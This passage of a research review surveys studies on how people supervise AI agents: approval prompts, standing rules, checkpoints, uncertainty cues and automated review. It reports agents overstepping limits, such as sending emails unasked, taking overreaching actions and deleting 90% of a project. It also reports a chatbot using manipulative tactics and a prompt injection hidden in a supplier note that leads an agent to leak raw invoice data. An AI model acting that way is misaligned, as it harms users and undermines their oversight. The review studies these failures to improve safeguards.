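When asked what had been most confusing or risky about the email task, all 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without checking with them. One added that "it did a good job with the information provided". Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", which means being unhappy that an agent acted without approval even though the user thinks the result was good.

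People can feel delegation regret even when an agent doesn't overreach. One student acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send an email, but still thought it should have waited for someone to review the text. The regret can also involve small things, as when eight students were surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file without telling them.

The study doesn't fully separate regret from disappointment with the result. The email also got the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may reflect a poor email. All the students did the tasks in the same order. They also used a version of OpenClaw that sends emails without a preview, so they may have been reacting to that design more than to agents in general.

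Still, wanting a say before an irreversible action is reasonable even when the agent is reliable. The study didn't test whether the students would have spotted a bad email in a preview.

### Beliefs that lag behind performance

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people's beliefs about an AI follow its reliability. The 240 participants got ten questions in each of three tasks, along with an AI whose answers were scripted. The AI was right 30% of the time at spotting grammar errors, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

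The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule. Under their version of it, each answer should change a person's belief by

(result − current belief) / (n + t)

The result is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and t is the number of answers seen so far. How firmly the person held their starting belief is n, expressed as a number of past answers. To estimate n, the researchers asked people beforehand how a right or wrong answer would change their minds.

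Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 70% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers. They then see three right answers and seven wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, their estimate should fall to 50%. People in the experiment moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, so this person would end up at about 60%.

The true lag may be smaller, because people's answers about how they would react are an imprecise measure of how firmly they held their beliefs, and that imprecision could exaggerate the lag. But the result stayed between 47% and 52% of the expected change under several ways of handling doubtful answers.

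Beliefs about the AI also carried over between tasks. For every 10 points higher someone rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. The researchers treat this as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. But people didn't know that the researchers had set the AI's accuracy separately for each task, and doing well at one task is usually some evidence of doing well at another. Carrying over beliefs is more dangerous when a system's abilities are uneven.

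People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy were the strongest predictor of whether they let it answer. Each 10-point increase in the accuracy they expected raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, while each 10-point increase in confidence in their own ability lowered them by about 14%. They also delegated less in the grammar task, where the AI did worst, so their choices broadly followed its performance. But people may also have found some tasks harder than others, which could explain part of this pattern.

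These people saw the correct answer after every question, which an agent's users rarely do. If an agent is right 80% of the time and its user notices only half of its mistakes (both figures are invented), the user will think it is right 90% of the time. Even someone who followed Bayes' rule perfectly would trust it too much.

### Does helping with the plan improve judgement?

People might learn more about an agent's reliability by taking part in its work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some people could edit the agent's plan, some approved or corrected each action, some did both and some did neither.

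The researchers counted trust as calibrated when someone trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one, and they scored trust in the outcome the same way. Taking part made no overall difference to calibration. In all four groups, people were right about the plan 50% or 51% of the time and about the outcome 64% to 66% of the time.

Half of the agent's original plans were flawed, so anyone who trusted all of them would also have scored 50%. People who couldn't edit the plans distrusted about 13% of the flawed ones and about 13% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of about zero. The flawed plans looked convincing, with clear numbered steps that covered most of the request. One put two currency exchanges into a single step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped one exchange.

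People's involvement sometimes improved the results. In the travel task, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and letting people correct its actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23% among those who hadn't edited the plan. But people made some sound plans worse by editing them. Involvement also took more effort and left people less confident, and it didn't make them better at telling sound plans from flawed ones.

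The study used GPT-3.5-turbo, a weak model by current standards. Today's agents probably produce fewer flawed plans, but the remaining flaws aren't necessarily easier to spot. Experience with automatic assistants didn't seem to help, since people who had used them more were slightly worse at judging outcomes (a correlation of −0.20).

### When the AI states how sure it is

An AI system could help people decide what to check by indicating how likely its answer is to be right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people in which the certainty an AI displayed affected people's confidence in their own decisions more than the correctness of its advice did. Both effects were small, at about 0.25 points for displayed certainty and 0.14 points for correctness on a seven-point scale.

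Like any trust signal, an expression of doubt is informative only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows how much this matters, using recordings of a puzzle game in which the AI model GPT-4.1 placed pieces according to a person's instructions. In the study, 210 people read the exchanges and said whether they would accept or question each placement. The table shows four versions of the AI's message, each presented without a view of the puzzle board. The d′ values are calculated from the average acceptance rates.

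| AI's message | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% | 0.02 |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 0.61 |
| Description, plus doubt about roughly half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% | 0.98 |
| Description, plus doubt based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 0.25 |

With the original message, people couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. A precise description of the piece helped because people could compare it with the instruction. Adding doubt helped further, but the researchers had used the correct answers to make it appear only on mistakes, which no real system could do.

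The last version is more realistic. The researchers asked the model how likely each piece was to be the right one, and added doubt whenever the probability was spread across many pieces. This measure was barely better than chance at identifying mistakes. People rejected many more correct placements than with the description alone, and their overall judgement was worse.

Stating uncertainty in numbers hasn't clearly worked better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading that showed the model's uncertainty about each word. Participants answered 66% of questions correctly without uncertainty information and between 62% and 65% with it, but the differences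 were not statistically significant.

Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often (73%, compared with 67%), whether its answers were right or wrong. Showing a score for each step was meant to encourage caution, but it led people to check less. They opened the AI's links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no scores, and also searched the web less. Their accuracy didn't clearly suffer.

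Numbers might still help, despite these results. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used typical scores rather than selecting good ones, and note that models often report high confidence in wrong answers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes a related problem in its title.

Earlier evidence on the effects of expressing doubt in words is also disputed. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments by Kim et al. and Xu et al. as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve trust and accuracy. Poelitz and colleagues cite work by Kim et al. as evidence that, with hedging, people accepted fewer answers but were no more accurate.

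An agent can also signal uncertainty by stopping to ask a question. Anthropic reports that Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Poelitz and colleagues gave the puzzle instructions to a newer model, GPT-5. It asked for clarification on 22% of the turns where GPT-4.1 had chosen the wrong piece and 11% of the turns where GPT-4.1 had chosen the right one. A question was therefore some evidence that an instruction was likely to cause a mistake.

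The absence of a question was much less informative. If half of all placements were wrong and a model asked questions at those rates, a placement made without a question would still have about a 47% chance of being wrong. Someone who checked the agent's work only when it asked for help would miss most of the mistakes.

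## Which agent interfaces have improved people's judgement?

A better interface should help people stop more of an agent's harmful actions without making them refuse more of its legitimate ones. It also shouldn't take much longer to use or leave people overconfident in their decisions. Few studies have measured all four outcomes. The one that comes closest tested approval prompts that explain an action's consequences.

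### Prompts that show consequences

An action can look harmless on its own and still do something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, published in November 2026, describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains a prompt injection, which leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. Even someone who read this request carefully would have no reason to refuse it, because the user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable.

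The researchers tested four interfaces, each with 20 volunteers:

- The plain prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient.
- The full log added the user's original instructions and a list of everything the agent had done, in order.
- The consequence prompt gave the same facts as the log but connected them. It quoted the user's restriction at the top. Just above the buttons, it stated that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that approving would send it to the auditor.

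People still had to compare the action with the restriction, because the consequence prompt didn't label the action a violation. The prompt highlighted the log entries its statement was based on, and people could open them to check it. These entries came from software that recorded the agent's actions, so they didn't depend on the agent's account.

Each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. The d′ and c values in the table are calculated from the paper's counts. A lower c means people were more inclined to refuse.

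| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | d′ | c | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 seconds |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence prompt | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 seconds |

People who saw the consequence prompt were more inclined to refuse than people who saw the plain one, but they also seem to have been better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. They stopped 76% of the harmful requests and refused 14% of the legitimate ones. If d′ had stayed at 1.26, stopping that many harmful requests would have meant refusing about 29% of the legitimate ones. However, the 0.52 rise in d′ is uncertain. Its margin of error is about 0.54 even if we treat every decision as independent,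 and the true margin is probably wider because each person made 12 decisions.

Most of the gain came from giving people more information. Harmful approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when people saw the full log instead of the plain prompt. Organising the same facts around the consequence lowered them by another 8.3 points. After statistical adjustment, this further fall was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. People also decided about five seconds faster with the reorganised version than with the log. It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the two interfaces.

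The researchers also reported that people's confidence was better calibrated with the consequence prompt. They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between how sure people were of a decision (from 0 to 1) and whether it was right (1) or wrong (0). Lower is better, and the score fell from 0.210 with the plain prompt to 0.143 with the consequence prompt. But the score also falls when people make more correct decisions. Someone who always gave their group's average accuracy as their confidence would have scored about 0.22 with the plain prompt and 0.16 with the other. So most of the improvement came from better decisions, and there is little sign that people got better at knowing when they were wrong.

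The extra information took effort to read. The consequence prompt doubled the time per decision, which would add about five minutes to a day with 18 prompts, and scores on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 27 to 43. People who answer prompts all day might stop reading prompts this long.

Harmful requests were also far more common in the study than they would be in everyday use. If only 20 of 1,000 requests were harmful and people behaved as they did in the study, the consequence prompt would stop six more harmful actions than the plain prompt, and about 57 more legitimate ones. But people would probably behave differently. With the plain prompt, the study's volunteers refused 45% of the harmful requests, while Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command per session, refused 13.6%. The tasks and the people differed too, but the gap is a reason to repeat the study with rare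 harmful requests.

Every consequence statement in the study was correct. When the researchers tested their monitoring software separately, it detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to decide on six. A user who had learnt to rely on the statements might approve the seven missed violations without looking further. The researchers say a future study should show people wrong or incomplete statements to see whether they notice.

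The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media communities. The researchers don't say whether they assigned participants to the interfaces at random, and they didn't register their analysis in advance. Showing people more evidence is therefore promising, but the case for it rests on one small study, and the case for organising the evidence around consequences is weaker.

### Rules that people write in advance

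People could decide beforehand what an agent may do, instead of judging each request as it arrives. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people, using the simulated day described earlier. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's requests and seven were overreach.

One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all the overreach, to the user. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

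| | Approved every action (34 people) | Automated review (44 people) | Wrote rules (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people asked to approve each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They saw fewer prompts than the people asked to approve each action, but didn't reliably save time.

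The rules settled few decisions because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask". As a result, 199 of this group's 245 overreach actions led to a prompt, and people approved 133 of them. Only 15 of the 245 ran automatically under "allow" rules. If people had approved the 199 prompts at the same rate as the group that was asked about every action, this group would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than the other group did. The weaker protection therefore came mainly from how people answered the prompts.

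Yan's study can't show why these users approved so many actions. They may have assumed that any action that reached them had already passed their rules, much as some people in Li, Dai and colleagues' study felt safer after seeing a warning. They felt no less in control than the other groups, so asking them only how they felt about the system would not have revealed that it gave them less protection.

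The rules group may also have been more permissive in general. Among the people Yan assigned at random, the completion rate for necessary actions was 3.8 points higher for those with rules than for those asked to approve every action. Combined with the fall in blocking, this gives a d′ of roughly 1.6 for the whole system of rules and prompts, compared with 1.8 for approving every action. The comparison is rough because some necessary actions ran automatically for the rules group, so people couldn't refuse them by mistake.

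The two groups still differ if we leave out the agent's call to the airport to confirm the flight, an overreach that many users would probably consider helpful. Among the people asked to approve every action, 88% allowed the call. On the other six actions, that group blocked the agent 68% of the time and the rules group about 45%, calculated from Yan's counts.

People's earlier answers also suggest that they approved some actions they didn't want. Before the simulated day, Yan asked whether an assistant should take certain actions automatically, ask first or never take them. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" was later asked to approve the same kind of action, and in 24 of those they did. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds once they saw the details, but the result is at least a warning that prompts can weaken limits people say they want.

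Yan also didn't assign everyone at random. After the initial recruitment, Yan added people only to the rules group to bring it closer in size to the others. Without these later recruits, the result was similar, with the rules group blocking 25.0 points less overreach than the group that approved everything (95% interval 9.8 to 40.2). This comparison includes only 16 people in the rules group, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the later recruits clearly didn't create it.

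The setting and the rules raise more serious doubts. Nobody's money or data was at risk, and the session took about 11 minutes. The rules also covered broad categories of action. A "never" rule for deleting things would have stopped the agent from removing an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do, but also from removing a duplicate itinerary, which was part of the task. In total, "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions and 11 necessary ones. Choosing "ask" was a reasonable response to that uncertainty, but people then still had to judge each action when it came up.

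### Approvals limited to similar actions

Narrower rules might let people settle more decisions in advance. An "always allow" button usually approves a tool for every purpose. Someone who clicks it to let an agent search a sales folder for prices may also be letting it search all their personal files, because both searches use the same tool.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConLeash, a system that offers narrower choices, such as allowing searches only within the sales folder. It then permits similar actions without prompting the user, and prompts again if the agent goes outside the limit. In a May 2026 test, 16 people each did three tasks with ConLeash and three with an ordinary prompt offering "allow", "deny" and "always allow". In four of the six tasks, the agent went beyond the request, for example by emailing confidential revenue figures to a contractor.

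People chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. These approvals let 41.9% of the agent's actions go ahead without a new prompt. People were more comfortable that later actions would stay within what they had intended (a median rating of 5 out of 5, compared with 3). Of the 16 participants, 15 preferred ConLeash.

That extra confidence is partly justified, because the approvals were narrower. But the researchers don't report how often people refused actions that went too far. ConLeash can make such an action trigger a prompt, but the people who wrote rules in Yan's study approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Participants also tested ConLeash on individual video calls with a researcher present, which may have encouraged favourable ratings.

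A separate test provides some evidence that ConLeash asks at the right moments. The researchers replayed 50 real work sessions containing 291 actions outside the limits of earlier approvals. ConLeash flagged 278 of them, and an ordinary "always allow" setting flagged none. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the researchers had identified the 291 actions using ConLeash's own definition of a limit, and an action can cross such a limit without doing harm.

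The most encouraging result for standing rules came from three further tasks, in which people wrote restrictions in their own words, such as "never send the w2 file to others". ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48, and the three failures came from vague wording, such as "don't touch my photos". So people can write firm and usable rules when they know exactly what they want to protect. But the researchers told them to write these restrictions, and everyday users may not think of one until something has gone wrong.

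### Choosing when to ask for confirmation

Agents also differ in when they stop to let the user check their work. If they stop after every step, people may find it quicker to do the task themselves, but if they stop only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a mathematical model that places checkpoints where they are expected to save the most time.

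A simplified version shows how the trade-off works. Suppose a task has *n* steps of *t* seconds each, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the user always spots a mistake when checking. An extra checkpoint after step *k* saves time on average if

(1 − *p*ᵏ) × (*n* − *k*) × *t* > time needed to check

The first part of the left side is the chance that something has gone wrong by step *k*, and the rest is the time the agent would have wasted by carrying on. In a ten-step task with 20 seconds per step, a checkpoint halfway through saves an average of 41 seconds if the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, but only 2.5 seconds if it gets each step right 99.5% of the time. A ten-second check is therefore worthwhile only with the first agent.

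Zhou and colleagues tested their full model with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, checkpoints cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229. The time fell by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it came late. Most participants (81%) preferred the checkpoints.

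These savings depend on how often the agent makes mistakes. Six of each person's seven tasks contained a mistake, and the agent's assumed accuracy in the model was only 87.5% to 93% per step. Many current agents do much better on tasks this short, so the same number of checkpoints could easily take more time than it saves.

The study also measured time rather than judgement. 83% of participants agreed that checkpoints helped prevent harmful errors, but the researchers didn't test whether people stopped more errors with them. In the model, the agent can redo any step it gets wrong, but a real agent can't unsend an email and may not be able to recover a deleted file. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring a checkpoint before any high-stakes action, however reliable the agent seems. The placement of checkpoints would then depend on what the next action could do as well as how likely the agent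 is to have made a mistake.

### Making people think before they accept

People can also approve an action at a checkpoint without thinking. Some designs try to prevent this by requiring them to reason first, such as by giving their own answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing functions. Medicine and aviation have long used similar ones, including checklists and pauses to consider another diagnosis.

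The best-known test of cognitive forcing functions with AI, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 people, predates today's agents. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the functions changed how people used AI advice, but made the system less pleasant to use and helped some people more than others. They reduced overreliance compared with simply explaining the AI's advice, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), but people often found the most effective ones frustrating.

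Ghosh and colleagues then tested whether similar methods help people review an AI's plan. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from an AI model, and planted an error in three of the tasks. Before deciding whether the work was ready, one group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. A second group had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

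People who examined assumptions accepted flawed work less often than those who considered "what if" questions. But neither group differed significantly from people who did neither, so this doesn't show that either exercise helped. People rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, although they did worse with them.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. In it, examining assumptions more than halved the odds of judging the work correctly, compared with no questions (an odds ratio of 0.45). The order of the four groups is also exactly reversed. This would happen if the statistical model had been set up by mistake to predict wrong answers instead of right ones, which would also explain the odd finding that more open-minded thinkers did worse. If so, examining assumptions did help, but the results as published conflict.

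Requiring more thought also showed no clear benefit in a test with chatbots. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery and favouring a brand. In some groups, a separate program warned people when it detected manipulation. The warnings alone reduced the share of manipulative recommendations people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either figure.

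The successful warnings changed people's behaviour but did not clearly help them recognise manipulation. Across the whole study, 80% of people never flagged a manipulative message. The main result covers only manipulative recommendations, so people may have become warier of the chatbot's advice in general. If so, these warnings resemble the web warnings that made people more cautious without improving their d′.

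### How the designs compare

The table also includes three designs from earlier sections: editing an agent's plan, summarising its work by requirement, and interrupting people when its output looks suspicious.

| Design | What improved | What got worse, didn't improve or remains unmeasured | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence prompt, compared with a plain prompt | Harmful approvals fell from 55.0% to 24.2%, and d′ rose from 1.26 to 1.77 | Legitimate approvals fell from 91.7% to 85.8%, and decisions took twice as long | Moderate for adding information, weak for organising it: 80 volunteers and unusually frequent harm |
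| Standing rules in broad categories (Yan) | Prompts fell from 18.0 to 10.9 | People blocked 20.1 points less overreach, with no reliable change in time or feeling of control | Moderate evidence against this version: 113 people, but a simulated day |
| Approvals limited to similar actions (Li, Khabra and colleagues) | Lasting approvals were narrower, and people felt more confident about what they covered | No reported rate of harmful actions refused | Weak for judgement: 16 people |
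| Checkpoints during a task (Zhou and colleagues) | Tasks took 13.5% less time | Slower when mistakes came late, and no measure of harmful actions stopped | Moderate for saving time with error-prone agents, none for preventing harm: 48 people |
| Questions about a plan's assumptions (Ghosh and colleagues) | People accepted less flawed work than with "what if" questions | No significant gain over asking no questions | Weak and contradictory: 214 people |
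| Warnings about a manipulative chatbot (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | People followed 53.7% of manipulative recommendations instead of 71.7% | Little recognition of manipulation, and no clear gain from a written response | Moderate for chatbot advice, untested for agents' actions: 150 people |
| Editing the agent's plan (He and colleagues) | People corrected some flawed plans | Trust was no better calibrated, and some sound plans got worse | Moderate evidence of no overall gain in calibration: 248 people, but an old model |
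| Summary by requirement (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | People may have found errors faster | People caught no more wrong answers and were more confident when they missed one | Weak: 12 people |
| Alert about suspicious output (Li, Dai and colleagues) | More people sensed a problem | Most still missed it, and every task contained an attack | Weak: 303 people, but unexplained changes in group sizes |

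## When is it better not to ask the user?

Consequence prompts, checkpoints and forcing questions are all meant to help people answer a question better. Designers can also remove the question, either by letting software decide or by making a wrong decision easy to undo. One reason to remove it is evidence that people approve most of an agent's requests, including many of those they should refuse.

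Poor answers alone don't justify removing a question, because a careless reviewer may still stop an occasional disaster. Compared with simply letting an action go ahead, asking is worthwhile if

p × h × H > (1 − p) × f × B + T

The left side is the average loss that asking prevents, which combines the chance that the action is harmful (p), the user's hit rate (h) and the size of the harm (H). The right side is the loss that asking causes. The user mistakenly refuses harmless actions at a false-alarm rate f, losing B each time, and spends time T reading.

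Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and would cost $500, refusing a harmless request wastes $2, and reading a prompt takes five cents' worth of time. If users stop 13.6% of harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and refuse 1% of harmless ones, each prompt saves 6.8 cents on average and costs 7.0 cents, so asking isn't quite worthwhile. If the harm would cost $50,000 instead, each prompt saves $6.80 on average, and asking is clearly worthwhile even though users approve most of the harmful requests.

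This calculation assumes that nothing else would stop the harm. If something else can, the prompt is worth much less.

### How browsers removed the question

Browser users once had to notice whether each site was encrypted. Few did, and the problem shrank mainly because websites adopted HTTPS, which encrypts the connection. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Chrome page loads using HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020.

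Chrome then made encryption its default. In 2022 it introduced an optional setting that tries HTTPS for every connection and warns the user only if the site doesn't support it. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google turned this setting on during 2026 for people using Chrome's stronger "Enhanced Protection" mode, and in October for everyone. The old "Not Secure" label was easy to miss, and it appeared only after the browser had made the unsafe connection.

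Chrome's new default is to ask permission before opening an unencrypted site, but most users rarely see the prompt. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes early Google figures showing that nearly 95% of desktop users see no such warning in a given week, and under 1% see three or more. Chrome also doesn't ask again about a site unless the user has stayed away for at least two weeks. Before the change, Google contacted the companies with the most unencrypted page loads, because when a company adds encryption, none of its visitors have to make the decision.

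These figures show how seldom Chrome interrupts people, but not how well they respond when it does.

For phishing and malware, software decides which sites are dangerous instead of asking the user. Google's Safe Browsing service, launched in 2005, identifies such sites for browsers and other products on 5 billion devices (Ackerman and Li, *Defending 1 billion Chrome users with Enhanced Protection*, 2025). By default, Chrome used to check sites against a list stored on the device, updated every 30 to 60 minutes. But most unsafe sites last less than 10 minutes, so many disappeared before the update arrived. In March 2024, Google switched the default to a list on its servers that Chrome checks in real time, and users didn't have to do anything (Google, 2024).

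People can still click past the warning, and the default check recognises only sites Google has already confirmed as unsafe. But users no longer have to spot most fakes themselves, which they did badly in the studies of the padlock and the green address bar.

Both changes concern questions that almost everyone would answer the same way, since hardly anybody wants a stranger to read their password. It is harder to decide an agent's actions without asking, because one user may want an email sent and another may not.

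### Narrowing what the agent can reach

An agent that can't open the user's bank account never needs to ask whether it may. Limits like this can also cap a loss without anyone having to notice that the agent has overstepped. In Yan's simulated day, for example, a payment card with a $50 limit would have let the agent buy the $35 ride and the $12 insurance, but not the $25 lounge pass as well.

The simplest way to limit a coding agent is to confine it to the project folder. In 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues could classify, the harm reached beyond that folder, to system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords. Confinement would have prevented much of this harm, though it wouldn't protect the project itself.

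Tight limits also block some legitimate work. In a test of 112 routine file tasks, Google's Gemini agent completed only 75%, mostly because it refused to touch files outside the project, while the other agents completed at least 96%. Users who find a limit too restrictive may switch it off. One user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

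### Making actions reversible

If software can undo an action, the user can decide whether to keep it after seeing its effects. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, the file system described earlier, around this idea. It stores the agent's changes separately from the user's real files, so the agent can return to an earlier version after any command, and the user can discard all the changes at the end. The agent can't accept its own changes.

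Nobody can undo the reading of a password, so YoloFS asks before the agent opens sensitive files.

The 11 tasks mentioned earlier each involved a routine command that secretly did damage, such as a formatting tool that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it saw the changes but considered them normal. One of these three involved a deployment script that copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original folder.

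The user could still have rejected the changes in those three tasks, but nobody tested whether real users would. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easier for the agent to spot.

YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On the 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and completed almost the same share of tasks (99% and 98%). Inside the project folder, where YoloFS could undo changes, the average fell from 0.8 to zero. For ordinary files outside the folder, it fell only from 1.1 to 0.9. A program answered the prompts, so the test measured how often the agent asked, not how well people answered.

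Being able to undo damage helps only if someone notices it in time. Suppose an action does $500 of damage, undoing it costs $5, and users notice in time in 90% of cases (all invented figures). The average loss falls from $500 to about $55, and $50 of that comes from damage that nobody noticed in time.

Some harm is permanent whatever the software does. In 40% of the public reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users recovered their data, users couldn't fully reverse the loss. Better storage would have saved many of those files, but it can't make a leaked password secret again. An email program can hold a message for a minute so the user can cancel it, but it can't take the message back once someone has read it.

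### Letting software review the action

In automated review, software rather than the user decides whether to allow an action before the agent takes it. In its March 2026 evaluation, Anthropic found that its check for Claude Code let through 17% of 52 real overreaching actions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones.

The first figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also drew these cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which the check may be better or worse at catching.

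At those error rates, if one action in 1,000 is harmful, the check lowers the chance of harm among the actions it allows from 0.1% to about 0.017%. In the $500 example, asking the user about each allowed action as well would save an average of only about 1.2 cents per action, well below the seven-cent cost of asking. In the $50,000 example, it would save about $1.16, so asking would be worthwhile. This supports Anthropic's advice that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

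In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Consent is harder to judge than danger because it depends on what the user meant. Deleting shared files is risky whoever asks for it, and the risk is usually clear from the command. When one user told Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a project's code), it tried to delete branches on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

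In both cases the user had given some permission, and the difficulty was deciding how far it extended. A user who approves one deletion hasn't necessarily approved the next. Anthropic hadn't found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Users know what they meant, so software could look for the danger and ask them what they intended, for instance with "Did you also want to delete the shared versions?"

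Anthropic has changed its view of who should use automated review. In March it recommended automated review mainly for people who would otherwise skip prompts altogether, and called it "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approved every action. After the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic began making it the default in Claude Code on 14 August, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists automated review as the built-in default for recent versions of Claude Code.

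### What people could lose

Only the user knows whether they want the $12 travel insurance. Standing rules can record some preferences, but most people in Yan's study chose "ask" for most kinds of action, which suggests they wanted to make these decisions themselves. These are good reasons to ask users what they want, but not to ask them whether a file is safe, which most can't tell from a prompt. Users may also have more to contribute when an agent offers a choice early, since Claude Code's users reject its plans far more often than its permission prompts.

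Removing the prompt can also make it unclear who is responsible. If software approves a purchase, there is no record of the user agreeing to it, and the user and the companies involved may blame one another. But approving a prompt is weak grounds for blaming a user who had no way to judge the action. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that oversight already falls almost entirely on users, who lack the means to do it.

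Automated review doesn't settle who should be responsible for a mistake, and the company that decides when to ask the user may profit from asking less. Anthropic reports that among its team and enterprise customers, users of automated review deliver about 25% more code changes. This possible incentive is a reason for outsiders to measure automated review's error rates too.

Mitchell and colleagues mainly worry that people will lose the ability to step in. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a system does, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about its current state, so they are least prepared when it fails. The paper reports no new experiment, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from people's own accounts.

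But Mitchell and colleagues think constant prompts wear people out. They recommend saving people's attention for decisions that need judgement, having them regularly do the work without AI, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. An employer could use the planted errors to measure reviewers' hit rate, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

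The loss of skill matters more if a person may someday have to take over. Hardly anyone needs to be able to check a website's certificate by hand, but an engineer who may have to repair a live database needs to know how it works and what the agent did to it.

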